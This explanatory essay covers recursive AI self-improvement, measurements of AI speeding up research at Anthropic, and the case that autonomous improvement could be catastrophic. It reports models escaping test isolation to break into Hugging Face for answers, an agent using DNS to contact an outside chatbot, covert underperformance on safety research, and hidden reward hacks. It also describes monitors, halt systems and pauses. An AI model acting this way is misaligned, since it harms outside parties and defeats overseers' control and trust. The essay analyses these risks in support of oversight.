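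This helps explain why Anthropic's documents worked and Jose and Stastny's didn't. Anthropic's added good examples, and the later rewards favoured good behaviour. Jose and Stastny's tried to make a model see cheating as acceptable, and the later rewards encouraged cheating. A system that explores without people could easily face rewards that encourage cheating if its checker has flaws.

Kutasov and colleagues' best results may also be unusual. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' findings, since they also found that practice on dilemmas resembling the test improved the test score but not behaviour in broader audits. Some alignment training does generalise well, but developers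 have to find out which kinds do.

Drift may also become harder to detect. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. For this reason, Lindsey's team is working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly. Højmark and Newman (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that a model sometimes considers how its training will shape later models, which could make tests of behaviour less reliable too.

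## AI systems that help build their successors

Most of the loops described so far use the same method throughout. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training games, but people had fixed the design of its network, its search and its training rule. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the method itself. They write training code, design experiments or choose data for a new model, which may then do the same work better for the model after it. As *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts, the idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence.

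When a self-play loop reaches the limits of its tasks or its network, as AdA did after about a month, someone has to redesign it. If AI systems can redesign it, the loop can continue past those limits.

The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly. It includes improvement through better code and hardware designs, data that one system produces and the next learns from, and specialisation among cooperating agents. The report places AlphaZero in the data category, so by its definition much self-generated exploration is already recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, which Anthropic has not achieved. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine meet only the broader definition, because each improved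 part of an AI system while people controlled the rest.

### What decides whether progress speeds up

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the last. The total time for all generations is

12 + 9.6 + 7.68 + … = 12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

If each generation of AI systems takes as long to build as the last, development doesn't speed up, even if AI does all the work. In a mixed case, the first generation takes 12 months. Nine of those months are research, which takes 20 percent less time with each generation, and the other three are experiments and training runs, which always take the same time.

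| Generations completed | Each takes 80% as long | Each takes as long as the last | Three months never shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 40 months | 60 months | 45 months |
| 10 | 54 months | 120 months | 70 months |
| 20 | 59 months | 240 months | 104 months |

In the mixed case, progress can never exceed one generation every three months, or four times the original pace. Even if infinitely many generations fit within 60 months, ability would not necessarily grow without limit. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would be only twice that of the first generation.

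The 80 percent figure depends on the returns to research effort. Suppose each generation does research twice as fast as the last, but the next improvement takes 1.6 times as much research because the easy ideas are gone. Each generation then takes 1.6 ÷ 2, or 80 percent, as long as the last. If the next improvement takes twice as much research, the pace stays constant, and if it takes 2.5 times as much, each generation takes 25 percent longer. Genewein and colleagues think research may well get harder, although better AI researchers might need fewer experiments. They want "recursive improvement scaling laws" for predicting from early data where progress will level off.

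Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Kwa (2026) uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

overall research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in computing)^0.45

Without more computing power, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research, and about 66 times as fast to increase it tenfold.

Faster research also speeds up only part of AI progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware multiplies the computing available for AI by 1.5 each year, higher spending by 2.5 and more efficient algorithms by 3, for a total of about 11. If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress alone, algorithms would contribute a factor of 9 instead of 3, and the total would be about 34. Progress that used to take a year would then take about eight months, rather than the six it would take if all three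 doubled in speed.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's mid-2026 figures are the most detailed any company has given about its own use of AI. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter, a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The extra code also created a new delay, because people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

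Claude performs best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the faster program must still pass the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In another experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0 percent meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two people scored 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and scored 97 percent after 800 hours of combined work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules,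 and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn while working with Claude. Models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20 percent of comparisons. The improvement is evidence of better judgement, though a Claude judge may favour the way Claude models reason.

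### From more code to more research

Kwa, of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, tried to estimate how much Anthropic's eightfold increase in code increased its research output. If coding took half of researchers' time before AI, research output in a standard economic model is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, so eight times the code gives about 2.8 times the research.

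Kwa concludes that code can partly replace other kinds of work, so that other work holds researchers back much less than it would if every piece of code needed a fixed amount of thinking and writing. In that case, even instant coding would only double a researcher's output, because the other half of the work would still take as long, and researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code. The conclusion assumes that researchers spend their time sensibly and that the extra code is useful.

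Both conditions are doubtful. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and people may ask for tools they barely need. Adjusting for a rough estimate of AI's wordiness lowers Kwa's figure to about 2. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, which would speed up research as a whole about 1.7 times by Greenblatt's formula. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the analysis.

Surveys of researchers don't settle how much AI increases their output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People can also be wrong about whether AI helps at all. Kwa recounts a 2025 METR experiment in which programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster,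 when it had made them about 20 percent slower.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's research staff use coding agents. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. Experiments per person reached a record, although the company's computing supply had also grown.

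These figures measure activity, and OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. A human stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, Google DeepMind attributes recent advances in its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, and agents already control part of the computing used to develop future versions. But if research is getting harder, AI's help may only be keeping the pace of progress steady, not increasing it.

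### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from outside the companies. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

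METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. The ratio was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

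The index measures how fast models improved but does not identify the cause. METR guesses that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, but calls this figure substantially uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

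The result matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company's private central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

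### Four pathways beyond human-level AI

Better AI researchers are only one possible way for AI to pass human level. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence. The longer DeepMind report defines superintelligence roughly as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

The first pathway is to keep scaling models, data and computing power. Even without better models, the cost of a fixed AI workload could fall fourfold a year, so that what costs $1 billion today would cost less than $1,000 in ten years. A company could then run vast numbers of human-level systems. The second is a change of paradigm, such as a new architecture or pretraining based on rewards, which is close to what Han and colleagues propose. The third is better coordination among many agents, which could divide up work as people in a company do. The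 fourth is recursive self-improvement, which could speed up the other three.

Self-generated exploration could contribute to several of these pathways. It could supply training data when human text runs out. Genewein and colleagues think it might also help with what they call the abstraction barrier, the possibility that models trained on human concepts can't form new ones from raw data. But they consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. A system that redesigns itself needs a reliable way to tell whether the new version is better, including at work beyond human ability. A proof checker can't do that, and neither can a fixed set of benchmarks, because models will soon master them.

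### Forecasts

Jack Clark of Anthropic predicted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that, by the end of 2028, an AI system will more likely than not be able to make a better version of itself fully autonomously. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that the speed-up METR measured puts events several months ahead of that scenario.

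Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In a simple version of the calculation, progress that took 24 months at the old pace takes 12 at the new one. If each further step of the same size takes half as long as the last, the next steps take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on, and all of them fit within a year. For a speed-up of m, the remaining time is 24 ÷ [m(m − 1)] months, so the answer is extremely sensitive to the measured speed-up.

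| Speed-up, from METR's estimates | Time for all later steps |
|---|---|
| 1.1, the lowest alternative analysis | 18 years |
| 1.4, models from all developers | 3.6 years |
| 1.9, the main estimate | 14 months |
| 2.8, the top of the confidence interval | 5 months |

The assumption that each step shrinks by the same factor is also unproven. METR compared only two periods, and the single speedup between them could equally be a one-time gain from coding agents.

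Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel, a podcaster, gave much longer estimates earlier in 2026 but changed his view largely because of AI's results in mathematics. He thinks persistence and wide knowledge will be even more valuable in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians value new concepts more than long lists of solved problems, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a method makes training cheaper or models smarter. The transformer, the network design behind modern language models, combined already published ideas, and Patel recounts an argument that someone could have invented it two years earlier.

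The comparison with mathematics is weaker for testing. A computer can check a finished proof with little computation, but a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as Anthropic's agents found with their supervision method, and large tests use scarce computing power. Measurable results also did not help the models much when Owen and Bye asked them to invent a training technique.

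Other researchers are less sure that progress will keep accelerating, or distrust the companies' motives. Genewein and colleagues think recursive self-improvement could lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities, taper off fairly quickly or fall anywhere in between. Anthropic describes a future in which progress stalls because more computing and data can't produce good research judgement, or because chips and energy run short, though it considers this unlikely. Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech computer scientist quoted in Scientific American, said the big AI companies were jumping on a "hype train". Commercial motives are a good reason to discount the companies' own surveys, but they don't explain METR's result as easily.

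Repeating METR's measurement would help show which of these forecasts is right. If progress compounds as in the simple extrapolation, Anthropic's pace should average about four times the old rate over the six months after the first assessment, and then keep rising. If coding agents brought a one-time gain, the pace should stay near twice the old rate.

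## The argument that autonomous improvement could be catastrophic

As AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, people get fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong. Some researchers argue that this could end in a catastrophe that nobody can undo. The argument has five premises:

1. Improvement loops can raise ability past the point where people supply the limits.
2. The loops optimise only a stand-in for what people want.
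3. Faults persist or grow from round to round.
4. Human and automated checks do not keep pace.
5. A very capable system with the wrong aims could do irreversible harm.

The five premises are not independent, because if AI systems soon surpass their designers, people will also find them harder to check and harder to stop. The chance that all five hold is therefore higher than the product of their individual chances. If each premise has an 80 percent chance, for example, that product is about 33 percent (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), and the chance of all five is higher.

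### Where the limits come from

People still set the limits of most self-improving systems. They wrote AlphaEvolve's evaluators, the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks and the scoring rules for Bailey and colleagues' Guide. The argument depends on a loop in which AI systems replace these evaluators, benchmarks and rules themselves. METR's estimate suggests that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but people still choose most of the problems.

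Silver and Sutton think delays in the physical world may act as a natural brake on self-improvement, because an agent that learns from physical experience must wait for physical results. AI might design a drug quickly, for example, but the trials can't finish overnight.

The need to wait for laboratory experiments would slow a system down in medicine and materials science. It is a much weaker limit in AI research, where most experiments run on computers, and in mathematics, where OpenAI's agents needed only 88 hours for the Navier–Stokes problem. A system could become far better at research and programming before it had to wait for a laboratory.

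A shortage of computing power is a better objection, because good ideas don't produce more chips right away. But a shortage slows the loop without limiting what it can eventually reach. The main benefit would be more time for people to find faults.

### Rewards that stand in for what people want

Steven Byrnes studies how to align agents trained by reinforcement learning. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that these agents will be the basis of powerful AI, but argues that nobody knows how to write a reward that would make such an agent care about people. He thinks Silver and Sutton's plan would produce an agent that cooperates only while cooperation serves its own goals.

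Byrnes considers their fitness example, where daily steps are part of the reward. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker. A much more powerful agent could force the user to exercise and stop anyone from switching it off. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward would give the agent a reason to pressure the user into giving good ratings.

A well-chosen reward can also fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it elsewhere. An agent can't carry out every plan it considers, so it relies on a learned estimate of how much reward each would bring. That estimate may be badly wrong for a plan unlike any the agent has tried. The real reward usually corrects the estimate afterwards, but this is too late if the plan was to copy itself to an outside computer or rewrite its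 own reward. Byrnes sees a similar difference between goals and reward in people. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though the drug would strongly reward the brain.

Silver and Sutton reply that users' reactions can keep correcting the reward, so signs of human concern would redirect a paperclip-making agent before it used up the Earth's resources. People do the same with each other when they change a target that someone is gaming. Silver and Sutton admit that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

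Byrnes answers that adjusting the reward only chooses among bad options. A reward that combines 100 measurements can be set in a huge number of ways, but he thinks all of them would lead a sufficiently capable agent to behave dangerously. He supports this with examples rather than a proof, and the worst examples assume an agent that can already overpower its user. With less capable agents, adjustment can work well. For example, when Bailey and colleagues added the Guide, their proposer stopped writing bloated theorems. The main question is whether people can find the right adjustments before an agent can resist them.

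The premise is weakest where the reward nearly matches the goal. A proof checker, for example, rewards valid proofs, which are what mathematicians want if the formal statement is right. A test with definite answers can be less safe, because a model can raise its score by stealing the answers instead of using the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls that isolated them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to steal answers that would improve their results, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

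OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* notes that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that the company could test their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The reduced safeguards make the incident weaker evidence about models in ordinary use, but they don't explain why the models targeted another company.

### Whether people can keep fixing the faults

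In experiments, models have carried a cheating habit into new tasks and have become deceptive after learning to cheat on programming tests. However, developers try to correct faults as they appear. They train an agent, watch it, change the reward or the environment if it misbehaves, and try again. Byrnes calls this "the usual agent debugging loop" and accepts that it works today. In one boat-racing game, for example, an agent collected points by circling endlessly instead of finishing the course. A designer could fix that by rewarding the boat for passing markers along the route.

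Byrnes also expected the loop to soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 without new ideas. Since then, some newer models have rarely cheated in tests, while others have cheated often.

He expects the loop to fail suddenly once agents plan well enough. An agent that expects its programmers to interfere with its plan can prepare for that, just as a person who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch. For example, it could behave well until the programmers can no longer switch it off.

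Debugging can also leave behind the faults that are hardest to see. Suppose a model starts with 50 visible faults and 50 hidden ones, and each round of fixes removes 90 percent of the visible faults but only 10 percent of the hidden ones. After three rounds, the model looks nearly perfect because almost no visible faults remain, but it still has about 36 hidden ones. Something like this happened in Google's small training run, where mentions of hacking became rarer while unmentioned hacks became more common.

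The best reply is that good behaviour can persist too. Kutasov and colleagues' improvements lasted at least through later training that rewarded harmlessness. Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model, so a fault need not be permanent if someone notices it.

### Whether the checks keep up

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* supports the fourth premise with a brief argument that current alignment methods depend on human supervision, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems that surpass them. The essay is still optimistic, because researchers can run real experiments on the problem as models improve.

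Checks can improve along with the models, since developers can use AI to monitor AI. OpenAI was already using this kind of monitoring on September 20, 2026, when an agent training on a search task found a gap in its isolation. The agent used DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the monitor detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the job after two and a half hours.

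The monitor worked, but staff responded slowly. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) explains that procedures OpenAI had announced in August required staff to pause the run at once if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. A kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI has since built a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the halt system goes down. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it doesn't depend on each researcher's program having its own off switch. But detection and review come before the decision to intervene, and with the times they took in September, an agent could still have been online for about 18 minutes.

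Checks by other AI systems could speed up the decision. Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that using AI to supervise AI is unlikely to help with the more autonomous learners he expects. He may be wrong, because monitors have to recognise bad behaviour, which can be easier than producing it. Researchers also want AI to develop better checks, but OpenAI found in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

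### What irreversible harm would require

A system can be very capable without having much power. *IABIED Book Review*, about the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes critics who say that clever people aren't especially dangerous. Others argue that an AI system would never truly want anything and so would remain harmless.

The objection that AI systems don't want anything is weak. OpenAI's models broke into another company while pursuing a better test score, and the damage did not depend on whether they had desires. The objection that AI systems lack power is stronger. To do irreversible harm, an agent would need money, computers outside its developers' control or willing human helpers, and would have to obtain them before anyone stopped it. OpenAI discovered and ended both the July and the September incidents.

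Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI systems will also be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. This is probably the best objection to the fifth premise, since a rogue agent would then face opponents of similar ability. But it holds only if the defending systems are trustworthy. If a company trains all its models in much the same way, its defensive systems may share the faults they are supposed to catch.

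Byrnes thinks a capable enough agent would hide its aims while it gathered resources and copied itself. No system has done this on a scale that threatened human control, so the case for his claim rests mostly on reasoning about future systems. People can't wait for full confirmation, because it would come only with the catastrophe itself.

### Staying close to human text

Byrnes exempts ordinary language models from his harshest conclusions. An agent that watches someone queue for ice cream learns something about queues and ice cream, but gains no reason to behave like that person. In pretraining, by contrast, a model that learns which word a person would write next will itself write that word in the same situation. Byrnes therefore thinks that when a language model acts kindly, the kindness probably isn't faked, because the model has mostly inherited its behaviour from people.

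Developers have a safety reason to start with human text and keep models close to it, because the models' behaviour then remains familiar and people can read their reasoning. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that moving away from human data and human ways of thinking may make AI harder to interpret.

Reward training usually keeps a policy near its base model through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. For a single answer y, the departure from the base model is

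ln(probability of y under the policy ÷ probability of y under the base model)

The KL divergence is the average of this quantity over the policy's answers, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. The penalty is β times the divergence.

Suppose training raises the frequency of one kind of behaviour from p to q and leaves everything else in the same proportions. The divergence is then

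q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

| New frequency | Divergence if it began at 1 in 100 | Divergence if it began at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.06 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 6.21 |
| 100% | 4.61 | 13.82 |

With β at 0.1, making the million-to-one behaviour universal incurs a penalty of about 1.38, which exceeds the full reward of 1, so it isn't worthwhile. For the behaviour that began at 1 in 100, the penalty is only 0.46. With β at 0.01, the penalty for even the million-to-one behaviour is just 0.14, so it provides little protection.

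The penalty depends only on probabilities, so if the base model gives a brilliant proof and a harmful plan the same tiny probability, the penalty discourages both equally. A penalty strict enough to prevent very strange behaviour therefore also prevents very strange discoveries, which are much of the reason for exploring.

The KL penalty also does not distinguish real solutions from hacks that earn the same reward. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the base model's probability of each by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Suppose the base model solves a problem honestly in 2 percent of attempts and cheats in 0.1 percent. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, the best policy solves it honestly 95 percent of the time and cheats about 5 percent. But if the base model solves it honestly in only 0.001 percent of attempts, the best policy cheats about 95 percent of the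 time. Staying close to human text therefore protects people much less on hard problems than on those the base model can already solve.

Human text isn't uniformly safe either, since it contains plenty of lies and manipulation. It is also the likely source of the link between cheating and wider misbehaviour that Jose and Stastny studied. Developers calculate the penalty on training tasks, so it may not restrain changes in unrelated situations. Some models trained with the usual penalty have still learned to hide hacks behind honest-looking reasoning.

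As training moves further from the base model, people lose some of this protection. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was already hard to read, and GPT-6 Astra's is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Fortune reports that OpenAI tries to train its models so that they don't learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Byrnes's reason for trusting a model's kindness also weakens, because the model's behaviour comes more from rewards and less from human examples. A system with no pretraining, such as the one Ineffable Intelligence plans, would lack both reasons for trust from the start.

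### Pauses and waiting periods

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that since the Hugging Face break-in it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest planned release for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes these decisions to the break-in and to early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the company's highest risk level for cyberattacks.

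OpenAI's second pause, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, lasted from September 20 to October 1. The company said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

In November, the company explained its wider approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company concedes that it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, as 日本時事新聞 reports. It therefore trains frontier models without an internet connection, monitors all their output and has its strongest models try to break the isolation. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it outside isolation and another before the public can use it.

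These measures address the premise about checks more directly than the premise about wrong aims, because they can contain a badly aligned model but don't make it well aligned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases, the structured arguments used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration.

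Companies can also weaken their voluntary promises. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Google DeepMind to reverse its backsliding on pause commitments and finds it unclear which body at the company could halt deployment without the executives' agreement.

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), staff at AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 1,300 frontier AI employees who backed the request. The companies signed a letter of the same name, but *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

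Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and proposed laws in its November sequel. One, which is meant to prevent fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, would require companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. If each model helps build the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most about six successive models a year, and a 90-day wait about four. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while models take a year to build, but a large effect if development becomes much faster.

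The actual delay would be shorter than the sum of the waits, because a company could keep using its older models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the 60-to-90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are highly uncertain medians that assume the rule covers every small improvement. If it covered only large jumps, a company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps.

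Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If the company kept it up, the wait would allow about 26 links a year, and Lifland estimates that it would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that the company also delayed one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued. Lifland thinks this would postpone dangerous abilities by only days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car instead of slowing down a little.

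Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. According to Condon, President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

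David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He was accusing established companies of seeking rules that protect them from competition. Mandatory testing and resident evaluators would burden a small developer more than Anthropic. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules, as Mowshowitz notes with approval. A company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to ask for either. The waiting period would also restrict the companies with the most capable models first, including Anthropic.
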